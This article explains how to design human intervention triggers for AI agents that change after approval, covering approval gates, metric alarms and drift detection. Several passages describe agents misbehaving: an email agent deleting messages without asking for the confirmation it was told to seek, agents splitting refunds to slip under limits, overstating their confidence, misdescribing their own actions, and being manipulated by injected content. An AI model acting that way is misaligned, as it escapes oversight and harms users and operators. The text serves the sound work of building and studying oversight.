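# When a person must step in: intervention triggers for AI agents that change after approval

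## What an intervention trigger is, and how an approved agent can change

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files or moving money. Organisations generally test and approve an agent before it works with real customers and accounts. Many agents keep changing after approval. They store notes on past work, gain new tools, or run on a model that the vendor has since replaced, so the agent at work in June may differ from the one the organisation approved in January. An intervention trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a person to review the agent's work, stop the agent or approve it again when a signal crosses a set threshold.

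People who decide case by case when to step in often disagree. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three trained annotators used the same rubric to mark the points in records of agents' work where a person should intervene. They agreed on those points only slightly more often than chance, and they showed no agreement on the type of intervention. A company that lets whoever is on duty decide will probably get different decisions from different shifts. If it sets a rule beforehand, everyone has the same rule and somebody can check afterwards whether staff followed it, though the rule may still be a bad one.

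### The four parts of a trigger

The signal is a quantity or event that the organisation can observe, such as the size of a payment or the number of errors in a day's sample. The threshold is the value of the signal at which someone must act. The required response is an action decided and written down beforehand. The last part is a person with the power and time to carry out that response.

Published rules often supply the first two parts and little else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact one:

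$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

The agent hands over to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a confidence threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. The formula doesn't specify who receives the case or what that person must do with it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) partly addresses this by having designers specify when a person steps in, who that person is, what the exchange consists of, and which channel it uses.

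Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, sets a stricter requirement that an escalation connect the flag to a named owner, the evidence, a verdict the owner can give, the work paused in the meantime, and the event that restarts it. Without those, Jarmak writes, "a flag is only a notification." Jarmak also separates authority, access, tooling and time, because a person can have one and lack another. For example, an engineer may have permission to cancel a software release but be unable to open the records that would show whether to cancel it.

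A more general account, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), requires the overseer to have causal power over the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Jarmak points out that nobody has validated these conditions as a universal test, so they serve better as a checklist than as a measured result.

### What a missing part cost Knight Capital

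In August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had a signal, a threshold and staff on hand, but nothing connected them. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In late July Knight installed new code on its order router, a program that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was full, and had never retested the function afterward.

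From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails referred to the router and to an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not generally read them on arrival, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks, and it eventually lost over $460 million. The SEC (2013) also announced a $12 million penalty.

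Besides the emails, Knight had another signal when senior staff saw an unusual volume of positions building up in one account as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display it, sent no automatic alerts, and was not linked to the router, so it could not stop the orders. Knight also had no written procedure for responding. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

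Before the market opened, staff had almost an hour and a half to act. After that, the eventual loss averaged about $10 million for every minute of faulty trading, which left no time for a careful diagnosis. At that speed the stop has to be automatic, and a person then decides whether to restart.

### How an approved agent changes

Knight's router changed because people modified it badly, not because it learned anything. An agent with a memory can change even when nobody modifies it.

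A hypothetical refund agent at an online shop reads customers' claims, looks up their orders and pays 2,000 refunds a day. Staff audit 200 of these, picked at random, by working out the right decision from each case file. When the company approved the agent, 1% of its refunds, or 20 a day, were wrong, meaning that the customer was not entitled to a refund under the shop's policy or was paid the wrong amount. At that rate, the audit finds two wrong refunds a day on average, and none on roughly one day in seven. The agent also keeps a memory of past cases and consults similar ones before it decides. A complete trigger might require the duty manager to suspend payments within the hour and review the agent's recent memories if a day's audit finds seven or more wrong refunds.

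The refund agent's behaviour can shift after approval in at least seven ways.

| What changes | An example in the refund agent | Has the agent learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets | The company retrains the model on last quarter's decisions | Yes |
| Stored memories | The agent saves a note on a claim it paid without a receipt | Yes |
| Skills or tools | The agent writes itself a routine for lost parcels, or an engineer connects it to a courier's tracking system | Yes for the routine, no for the connection |
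| Instructions | The agent revises its own guidelines, or a manager rewrites them | Only if the agent's experience drove the edit |
| The underlying model | The vendor swaps in a new version | No |
| The phase of the task | The agent finishes checking a claim and begins to pay it | No |
| Inputs only | A storm delays thousands of parcels and unusual claims flood in | No |

A learning agent is one whose weights, memory, skills or instructions change through use after approval. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes this process as a loop. The agent acts and receives feedback, and an update mechanism turns the record into candidate changes. A selection step picks one or none, and the system commits any selected change, so a slightly different agent handles the next task. Selection normally favours whatever seemed to work, but Chen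 and colleagues insist that success on one task is only evidence that a lesson is useful and does not authorize its wider reuse.

Suppose the refund agent pays a long-standing customer who has lost the receipt, after the courier confirms that the parcel never arrived. The decision is right, and the agent records it accurately in its memory. Weeks later, a stranger asks for a refund with neither a receipt nor a courier's confirmation. The agent retrieves the note and pays again. The note is still accurate, but the agent has treated an exception as a rule. Chen and colleagues therefore separate permission to store a memory from permission to use it to guide later actions. They also cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe.

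Changes that involve no learning can also invalidate an approval. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) describe how the evidence behind an approval becomes less reliable as memory accumulates, tools change their formats, or the workload shifts. This can happen even if the agent never fails a test it passed at release. They propose stating in advance which changes invalidate which evidence, and how much testing must follow. The change itself then acts as the trigger. For example, when an agent that pays refunds gets a new model version, someone must retest it before it pays another, whatever its error rate. There is little research on this. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

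### New inputs and new right answers

The last row of the table covers two kinds of change in the world around an agent, which call for different repairs. If X is a claim and Y is the right decision on it, P(X) describes which claims come in, and P(Y|X) describes the right decision for a given claim. Specialists call a change in P(X) alone virtual drift and a change in P(Y|X) real drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives an example of each. A weather model faces virtual drift when it begins to receive winter data, and a diagnostic model faces real drift when a new strain of an illness changes what the same symptoms indicate.

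The word "virtual" is misleading, because the change can do real damage. Suppose 90% of the refund agent's claims are simple ones, which it gets wrong 0.5% of the time, and 10% concern damaged goods, which it gets wrong 5.5% of the time. Its overall error rate is then the approved 1%. After the storm, damaged goods make up 40% of claims. The agent and the policy are the same, but the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5.5%, or 2.5%, and the shop pays 50 wrong refunds a day instead of 20.

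The shop might instead cut its return period from 60 days to 30 without updating the agent. If 8% of the refunds go to customers in their second month after purchase, those refunds all become wrong immediately, and the error rate rises to about 9% even though the incoming claims look the same as before.

According to *What Changed?* (2026), real drift calls for retraining, while virtual drift calls for reweighting the existing data or collecting more, because retraining in that case wastes labelled examples and can make the model's confidence less reliable. (For the refund agent's new return period, correcting a line in its instructions might be enough without retraining.) Common detectors do not help operators choose between these repairs. Detectors that track the error rate classify every alarm as real drift, even on test streams where only the inputs had changed. Detectors that compare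 inputs can report only virtual drift, so they miss every case in which only the right answer has changed.

Switching detectors would not fix that second blind spot. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that without labels, meaning known right answers, a monitor can detect drift only if the inputs have changed. Of the refund agent's 2,000 daily payments, only the 200 that are audited get labels. The new return period would therefore show up only in those audits, since customers seldom report refunds they weren't owed.

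Both definitions concern changes in the world in which a model works. A learning agent can also change its own decision on the same claim. The shop could check for this by running a fixed set of old claims through the agent every week. If the answers shift by more than the model's ordinary randomness, the agent has changed, though the test doesn't show whether it has improved.

### Approving before the act, or watching during it

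Triggers also differ in whether the agent can continue when the person doesn't respond. At an approval gate, which engineers call having a human in the loop, the agent must wait until someone agrees. With a human on the loop, the agent keeps working unless the person watching it interrupts. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two common arrangements besides the approval gate: review of the results after the agent has acted, and escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal makes it stop and call in a person.

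How long a task can wait for a person depends on its pace. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) separates continuous control, as in a self-driving car, from case-by-case decisions, such as insurance reimbursements. A refund is a case-by-case decision and can wait overnight without harming anyone. The number of actions limits human review more than their pace does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action.

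A person can believe an approval gate is in place when there is none. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had first tried it on a small "toy" list. On her full inbox, which was too large for the instructions she had used in the trial, it began deleting messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Yue had meant to approve the agent's actions, but her only gate was an instruction in the agent's own input, and when that failed she could only watch until she reached her computer. Jarmak's general rule is that an instruction an agent merely remembers enforces nothing, and a gate has to block the action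 from outside the agent.

There are five competing views on how a person should oversee an agent. The person could approve every consequential action, step in when measurements trigger an alert, give the agent more freedom in stages as it passes tests, approve a plan of permitted changes in advance, or set outer limits that the agent's learning cannot change. Supporters of these views disagree mainly on three questions of fact: whether people notice the problems they are shown, whether a monitor can distinguish learning from harm, and whether an approval still holds after the agent changes.

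## The case for a person approving each consequential action

Supporters of approval gates argue that a person can stop a harmful action without knowing whether the agent has changed. A wrong refund of $900 costs a shop $900 whether the error came from the agent's original instructions, a note it saved last week or a new model from the vendor. If every refund above $200 needs a person's approval, the amount alone triggers the review, so someone can refuse the payment even if the company hasn't detected a change in the agent or decided whether the change was an improvement.

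### Why the check comes before the act

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even thorough testing before release does not remove the need for a person to judge an agent's actions while it runs. Developers build agents to handle varied situations without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers. Deciding which actions need approval is more manageable than testing every sequence. An agent with ten possible actions that takes six steps per case has a million possible sequences, but the company has only ten actions to sort into those that wait for a person and those that don't.

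Other safeguards fit agents less well. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that an emergency stop depends on someone foreseeing which events should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. Restoring last week's version of the shop's agent, for example, doesn't recover the money.

Companies that sell agent software recommend human approval for a limited set of actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests that people oversee actions such as cancelling orders, authorizing large refunds and making payments until confidence in the agent grows. Amazon's cloud-computing guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, adds deleting data and communicating with outsiders, and warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp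 approvals. At three minutes each, the refund agent's 2,000 daily refunds would take 100 hours to review. If 100 of them exceed $200, reviewing only those would take five hours.

Mitchell and colleagues support gates but warn that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They would reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement and suggest offering the reviewer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how well such gates work.

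### Sorting the actions and setting the limit

The company begins by listing what the agent can do. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on whether the tool only reads data or also changes it, whether anyone can undo the change, what permissions the tool needs and how much money is at stake. The refund agent's list might look like this.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Rule |
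|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing to undo | Very small | Proceed |
| Ask a customer for a receipt | No | Very small | Proceed |
| Pay a refund of up to $200 | Seldom | Up to $200 | Proceed if the agent is confident enough |
| Pay a refund above $200 | Seldom | More than $200 | Wait for a person |
| Change the bank account that receives a refund | Only until the next payment | Possible fraud | Wait for a person |
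| Delete a customer's records | No | Lost evidence | Never |

Some actions look more harmless than they are. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which sorts agents' actions into execute, ask and refuse, gives the example of marking an invoice as paid. That looks routine, but it can move the invoice into a state that is harder to reverse. Similarly, renaming a file can break links that other people rely on.

Designers disagree about what should decide which actions need approval once the agent is running. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for agents that work alongside people, has a language model assess each proposed action in context and require approval when it is unsure. AWS would let a model advise but would use fixed rules for the final decision, because a model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent can be manipulated in the same way. For example, a customer's message might contain text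 written to make a large refund look routine. Because the refund amount is a number, the shop can set a limit on it in a fixed rule. A model is more useful where the risk depends on wording, as in an email to a customer.

With values for the refund agent, the escalation rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* becomes:

$$\text{ask a person} \iff \hat{p} < 0.96 \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{amount in dollars} > 200$$

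Here p̂ is the agent's own estimate of the chance that its decision is right. A $60 refund with an estimate of 0.98 goes through, the same refund with an estimate of 0.90 waits for approval, and a $900 refund waits however confident the agent is. The set of irreversible actions includes bank account changes. The shop seldom gets refunded money back, but the set can't include refunds because then all 2,000 would wait. For refunds, the dollar limit has to take the place of the irreversibility test.

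The confidence threshold follows from two costs, as *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows. If the agent asks, the company pays for a review, at cost c_ℓ. If the agent acts alone with a chance p of being right, the company expects to lose (1 − p) times c_w, the cost of an error. The two amounts are equal at

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

and below that value asking is cheaper. If a review costs $2 in staff time and a typical wrong refund costs $50, the threshold is 1 − 2/50, or 0.96. The same reasoning can justify the $200 limit. At the approved error rate of 1%, an unreviewed refund of $200 carries an expected loss of $2, which is exactly the price of a review. This assumes that large refunds go wrong as often as small ones and that the reviewer catches every error, which is optimistic.

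Learning can undermine the confidence condition. Suppose the agent becomes overconfident and reports 0.97 for $50 claims that it gets right only 93% of the time. Those claims now go through without review, although each carries an expected loss of $3.50 and a review would cost $2. The other two conditions are the stronger part of the gate because they don't depend on the agent's reported confidence, but they can still go out of date. When the storm raised the agent's error rate to 2.5%, the break-even amount fell to $80, but the gate would still have stopped only refunds above $200. Although the gate can work without any knowledge of the agent, the company needs to know the agent's error rate to set the limit correctly.

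### From the pause to the payment

When the agent proposes a listed action, the software around it has to hold the action back. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that its toolkit records an interruption instead of executing the action, then returns the pending request with a saved copy of the agent's state. After someone approves or rejects the request, the same run continues from that copy, even if the decision comes much later. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves the conversation and the working files before it announces the question, so that an answer can never refer to work that no longer exists.

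The reviewer then needs to see the real action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) demonstrates the risk with a web page whose "Save draft" button transfers 5,000 to a stranger. A confirmation message built from the label leads the person to approve the transfer. The paper's card instead takes the verb, recipient and amount from the pending action, flags the risk and makes "Deny" the default. For the refund agent, the card should show "$260 to this bank account", taken from the payment request, rather than the agent's description of a goodwill gesture.

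There is less agreement on how much else to show the reviewer. AWS recommends showing the agent's reasoning, data sources and likely consequences. OpenAI's advice on cybersecurity work limits the context to what the reviewer needs to evaluate the action. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, and suggest that the reviewer record a decision before seeing the agent's. A refund reviewer could read the claim and the order, enter an amount, and only then see what the agent proposed. That takes longer, but it prevents the agent's figure from influencing the reviewer's first judgement.

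The responses available to the reviewer also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval mechanisms in research systems and products, finds that the simplest offer only "allow" and "deny". Others let the reviewer edit the action before approving it, for instance by reducing a $260 refund to $210.

If nobody answers an approval request in time, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) provides for either ending the operation or holding it. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. For a refund, ending and holding both prevent the money from being paid without approval, but holding is fairer because a customer with a valid claim shouldn't lose it when a reviewer is away.

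An approval can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose a $260 refund waits overnight, and meanwhile a colleague pays the same customer over the phone. If the agent resumes, the customer receives the money twice. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with AI coding agents, recommends showing people what a resumed run will repeat and marking retried changes so that they can't duplicate earlier work. The shop's payment software should also look up the order again just before paying. If the amount, the recipient or the status of the claim has changed, the old approval no longer applies and the reviewer has to decide again.

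### What Article 14 requires

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems, but it seldom requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. An approval gate is one way to let overseers disregard an output, but a provider could choose another.

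*Article 14 human oversight* comes closest to requiring approval before each action in its rule on biometric identification, which bars anyone from acting on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule makes exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers two checks disproportionate.

A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or serves one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. A refund agent would probably fit neither group. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the European Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, so adding a reviewer would not take a system out of the high-risk category. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and on 2 August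 2028 for the regulated products.

Gardhouse and colleagues find two weaknesses in these rules. Providers must build in or specify oversight measures, but the organisations that use the systems have few legal duties to carry those measures out. They must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. Article 14 also relies on people being able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions, which they often can't. A gate reduces the second problem because the reviewer looks at each action before it happens, but it doesn't help with actions that never reach a reviewer.

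### When the agent outgrows its list

The refund agent's list dates from January. In March an engineer adds a tool that issues store credit. The list's limit covers only refunds, so the agent can give away $900 in credit without stopping for approval.

The usual reply is to refuse anything that isn't on the list. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does this by returning an error when an agent calls an unknown tool. But it asks for approval only if a developer has marked the tool as needing it, so a newly registered tool that nobody has marked runs without approval. The default has to cover unclassified tools as well as unknown ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a milder default, in which the software blocks forbidden actions, allows listed safe ones and sends everything else to a person. This keeps new tools usable from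 the first day but gives people more requests to review. For a payment tool, it is safer to refuse all calls until someone has classified it.

An agent may also write a new routine that uses existing tools. If the refund agent writes one for lost parcels, a gate on the payment tool still stops any large refund the routine requests. OpenAI recommends placing checks beside the tool that produces the effect, because checks attached to an agent's input or output don't run at every step of a longer workflow.

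Standing approvals create a similar problem, because permission given to an agent in January still applies in June, when the agent may have changed. AWS advises tying each approval to a specific command or resource, keeping it revocable, and having people reconfirm riskier approvals at set intervals. It rules out blanket permission for a whole type of action.

Splitting a payment is harder to stop. Refunds above $200 wait hours for approval, while smaller ones close a complaint at once. An agent that remembers what settled complaints quickly may therefore learn to answer a $600 complaint with four refunds of $150, even if it has no intention of evading the limit. Each refund passes on its own, and the company misses the harm they do together because it sorted ten actions instead of a million sequences. Some automatic checks have this gap by design. *WebGuard* (2025) instructs its model to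 rate only the current action and to ignore how it might contribute to later steps.

Running totals close much of the gap. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), which deals with military agents, gives each action a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible. The agent adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a budget set by the commander, it must pause until a person authorizes it to continue. The shop can total dollars instead, but it must choose carefully which payments to add together. If its refunds average $50, it pays out about $100,000 on a normal day and might cap the daily total at $120,000. Twenty complaints settled at $600 each would add only $12,000 and stay under the cap. A limit of $200 per customer per month would stop the second $150 payment. The daily cap is still useful against a sudden surge of payments like Knight Capital's. Both totals must include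 store credit, or the agent could continue its habit by issuing credit instead. The monthly limit will also send some honest customers with several small claims to a reviewer.

These totals work only if the agent can't reset them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a design that keeps budgets and approval points in software outside the agent. The prototype was run 50 times on each of three test applications. Those runs show that software can make an agent wait for approval, but a script approved every request, so they provide no evidence about what people would decide.

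Approvals may influence how an agent words its later requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired reviewers quickly approve fluent, confident requests, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then favours more such requests. They argue that this could happen without anyone intending it, though they don't show it happening in a working agent. A refund agent that remembers which explanations won approval could come to favour them in a similar way. If the reviewer's card comes from the payment request and the order records, the agent has less chance to sway the reviewer through its wording.

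After the shop cut its return period, the number and size of the agent's refunds stayed the same, so no limit on amounts would catch the wrong refunds to second-month customers. If those customers' claims are spread evenly across all amounts, the person reviewing the 100 large refunds would see about eight of them a day, and would reject them if they knew the new policy. About 152 smaller ones would go through. Eight rejections for the same reason in one day would be a clear warning about the rest, but only if someone was counting them.

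## The case for measurements that call a person

Metric-based triggers call in a person when a measured quantity, such as the number of refunds a reviewer rejects in a day for the same reason, crosses a threshold. Supporters argue that most of an agent's actions are routine, so people should step in when the evidence shows a change. They also argue that slow deterioration can't be seen in any single action. If the refund agent's error rate rises from 1% to 2%, each wrong refund looks like the earlier ones. Someone who checked 50 refunds a day would find, on average, one mistake a day instead of one every two days, and could easily attribute the difference to chance.

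Organisations tend to judge a language model by whether a given answer is good. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes that they also test whether the system's behaviour has changed. They would score each interaction, learn how the scores vary while the system works well, and set an alarm for lasting departures from that pattern. An alarm might start an audit, call a human reviewer or suspend a feature. Xie offers no experiments, but hospitals already use these methods to monitor their own staff. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* describes how a hospital can find out whether a new surgical team has made care better or worse.

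A metric-based trigger can fire only after some harm has happened. It therefore suits the refund agent's small payments, where a typical mistake costs $50, better than changes to a customer's bank account, where the first mistake may be fraud.

### From a control chart to a cumulative sum

The simplest tool is the control chart. Staff plot a measurement each day and investigate when it falls outside limits set k standard deviations from the mean:

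$$\text{limits} = \mu \pm k\sigma$$

For the shop's daily audit, the mean is two wrong refunds and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 1.41. If k is 3, the upper limit is 6.2, so the shop calls the duty manager when the audit finds seven or more wrong refunds in one day. While the agent's error rate stays at 1%, this happens by chance on about one day in 230. If the error rate doubles to 2%, it happens on only 11% of days, so the alarm takes nine days on average.

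The chart is slow because it treats each day separately. Five wrong refunds on Monday, six on Tuesday and five on Wednesday would not set it off, although three such days in a row are very unlikely at 1%. A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries the evidence forward from case to case:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h$$

Here S is a running score, w is the weight of the latest audited case, and h is the alarm line. The weight is the logarithm of a ratio. It compares how likely the result would be at the error rate the shop fears (2%) with how likely it would be at the approved rate (1%):

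$$w_{\text{wrong}} = \ln\frac{0.02}{0.01} = 0.693, \qquad w_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{0.98}{0.99} = -0.0102$$

About 68 correct refunds offset the effect of one wrong refund on the score. At a 1% error rate, there are 99 correct refunds for each wrong one, which is enough to bring the score back to zero. At 2%, there are only 49, so the score climbs. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of correct refunds can't push it low enough to hide a later decline.

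With h at 5, the Monday-to-Wednesday run would raise the alarm on Wednesday. A separate cumulative sum could track the large refunds that people already review. After the shop shortened its return period, about nine of each day's 100 large refunds were wrong, and one such day raises the score from zero to 5.3.

An alarm also gives the manager a rough estimate of when the trouble began, which is the last case at which the score was zero. The manager can start by reviewing the memories the agent saved around then.

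### False alarms against delay

Two averages describe how well such a trigger works. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, defines them for a monitor that watches a model's text for invented claims. The false-alarm interval is the number of healthy observations before a spurious alarm, and the detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. For the refund agent, standard approximations give

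$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{h - 1 + e^{-h}}{0.00391}, \qquad \text{false-alarm interval} \approx \frac{e^{h} - h - 1}{0.00312}$$

where 0.00391 is the score's average rise per case at a 2% error rate and 0.00312 is its average fall per case at 1%.

| Alarm line h | Audited cases to detect a rise to 2% | Days | Audited cases between false alarms | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 770 | 3.9 | 15,900 | 80 |
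| 5 | 1,020 | 5.1 | 45,700 | 228 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 6.4 | 127,000 | 635 |
| 8.4 | 1,890 | 9.5 | 1,420,000 | 7,100 |

The formulas assume that the score lands exactly on the line, but a wrong refund adds 0.69 at once and usually carries the score past the line. Allowing for that raises the figures for h = 5 to about 1,090 and 58,000 cases. The cumulative sum still detects the doubling in five or six days, compared with nine for the daily chart, without giving more false alarms. At 20 extra wrong refunds a day and $50 each, the wait costs a little over $5,000 instead of about $9,000.

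Each extra point on h adds about 256 cases, or a day and a quarter, to the delay, and nearly triples the time between false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. A false alarm every 80 days is acceptable if the duty manager only has to spend an hour reading recent memories, but the shop will want fewer false alarms if each one stops payments to customers. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), a guide to software for monitoring hospitals, offers another way to choose h. It simulates a hospital with no decline and sets the line so that the chance of any false alarm in a year is 5%. For the refund agent, that standard requires an h of about 8.4, which increases the delay to nine and a half days.

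The same trade-off appears when the monitored agents are learning. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), settings that detected a change sooner also raised many more alarms before the change and repeated alarms after it.

A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. Itkin points out that a text of about 120 tokens (the word fragments a model writes) gives a monitor about 120 chances to raise a false alarm. A limit of one false alarm per 100 texts therefore requires a rate near 0.01% per token. For the shop, a false-alarm rate of 1% per audited case means two false alarms a day. Each extra chart adds false alarms. Ten independent cumulative sums with h at 5 would together give one about every 23 days.

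Attaching different responses to different thresholds can ease the trade-off. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes this for banks, using a measure of how far an agent's stated reasoning has moved from approved examples. Crossing the first threshold raises a flag, and a person reviews a sample of recent reasoning while the agent keeps working. The software takes the agent offline if the measure reaches 1.5 times that threshold, or if the flag stays open for more than two days for the riskiest agents or fourteen for the least risky. The shop could likewise have the manager read memories when S passes 4 and suspend payments when it passes 6.

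Narayanan and Nagaraj also found that a badly set threshold can easily overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5%. A common shortcut sets the threshold by comparing two halves of the 500 approved examples, but the live monitor compares all 500 with only 100 recent ones, a smaller sample that varies more by chance. With that shortcut, the monitor flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the riskiest group. With a threshold calculated for the right sample sizes, it flagged all seven altered agents in their simulation and none of the ten healthy ones. The data were synthetic and the alterations large, so the results are better evidence of the calibration error than of how well the monitor would work in a bank.

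### Declines that the weights don't fit

The weights above suit a rise to 2%, and they also work well for larger ones. The alarm would have needed about 600 audited cases, or three days, to detect the rise to 2.5% caused by the storm, and about 100 cases, or half a day, to detect the rise to 9% after the return period changed.

The alarm is slower to detect smaller rises. The score climbs on average only if the error rate exceeds 1.44%, the point at which there are 68 correct refunds for each wrong one. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.3%, the score still tends to fall, so the alarm goes off only after an unlucky run of errors, which takes about 6,500 cases, or a month. Even then, the alarm wouldn't prove that anything had changed. Suppose the shop had tested the agent on 2,000 claims before approving it and found 20 wrong, an error rate of 1%. The standard error of that estimate is 0.22 percentage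 points, so the agent's true rate might have been 1.3% from the start. In that case, it would set off the alarm about once a month without having changed.

In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result and apply it to agents' memories. Many agents decide whether to keep a memory by counting votes for and against it. One such method, ExpeL, gives a new memory two points, adds one for each vote in favour, subtracts one for each vote against, and deletes the memory when its score reaches zero. Zhou and colleagues model this as one vote each time the memory is used, in favour if it gave a right answer and against if it didn't.

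Suppose a memory gains a point each time it is right and loses one each time it is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time for 200 uses, it builds up about 180 points. If the facts then change and it is right only 75% of the time, it still gains a point every two uses on average. Zhou and colleagues calculate at least an 89% chance that ExpeL's counter never deletes it. To detect the decline quickly, a failure must subtract about seven times as much as a success adds, and the score must not accumulate credit from past successes. The stale memory is then deleted after about 41 uses, 5.7 times as fast as when successes and failures count equally, at the same rate of false deletions.

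They also tested this on questions about facts they had deliberately edited. ExpeL-style counters and a similar method, ACE, left about half the outdated memories in use at the end of the test, while a correctly weighted cumulative sum left 2%.

The refund agent's note about paying without a receipt could have its own score in the same way, but audited cases would accumulate slowly. If the agent uses the note 20 times a day and random audits check about two of those uses, collecting 41 checked uses takes about three weeks. The shop could speed this up by auditing more of the refunds that rely on new notes.

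A cumulative sum can also account for the difficulty of each case. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* estimates each patient's risk of death from the patient's characteristics, so a surgeon doesn't set off the alarm merely by treating sicker patients. A similar chart for the refund agent would use a higher expected error rate for damaged-goods claims than for simple ones, so it would stay low during the storm. The plain chart would still raise an alarm, as it should. If only the plain chart raises an alarm, the manager should look first at the incoming claims rather than at the agent's memory.

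### AEGIS: four decisions and a separate alarm

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete set of triggers for medical AI that retrains on new patients, designed partly for American rules that let a regulator approve planned changes in advance. The main experiment used a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, the model retrains with a new batch of patient records. AEGIS then tests the new version on a fixed set of 4,067 patients kept out of the training data, and uses the newest batch to test the version already in use. The first test leads to one of four decisions about the new version, and the second can raise an alarm about the version in use.

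The rules use sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model catches, and specificity, the share of patients without sepsis it clears. They also use a drift score, the share of 34 monitored inputs, such as heart rate, whose distribution has shifted by a statistically significant amount. AEGIS checks the rules in this order and applies the first one that fits.

| Version | Main conditions | Result |
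|---|---|---|
| New | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| New | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version (0.723) | Clinical review |
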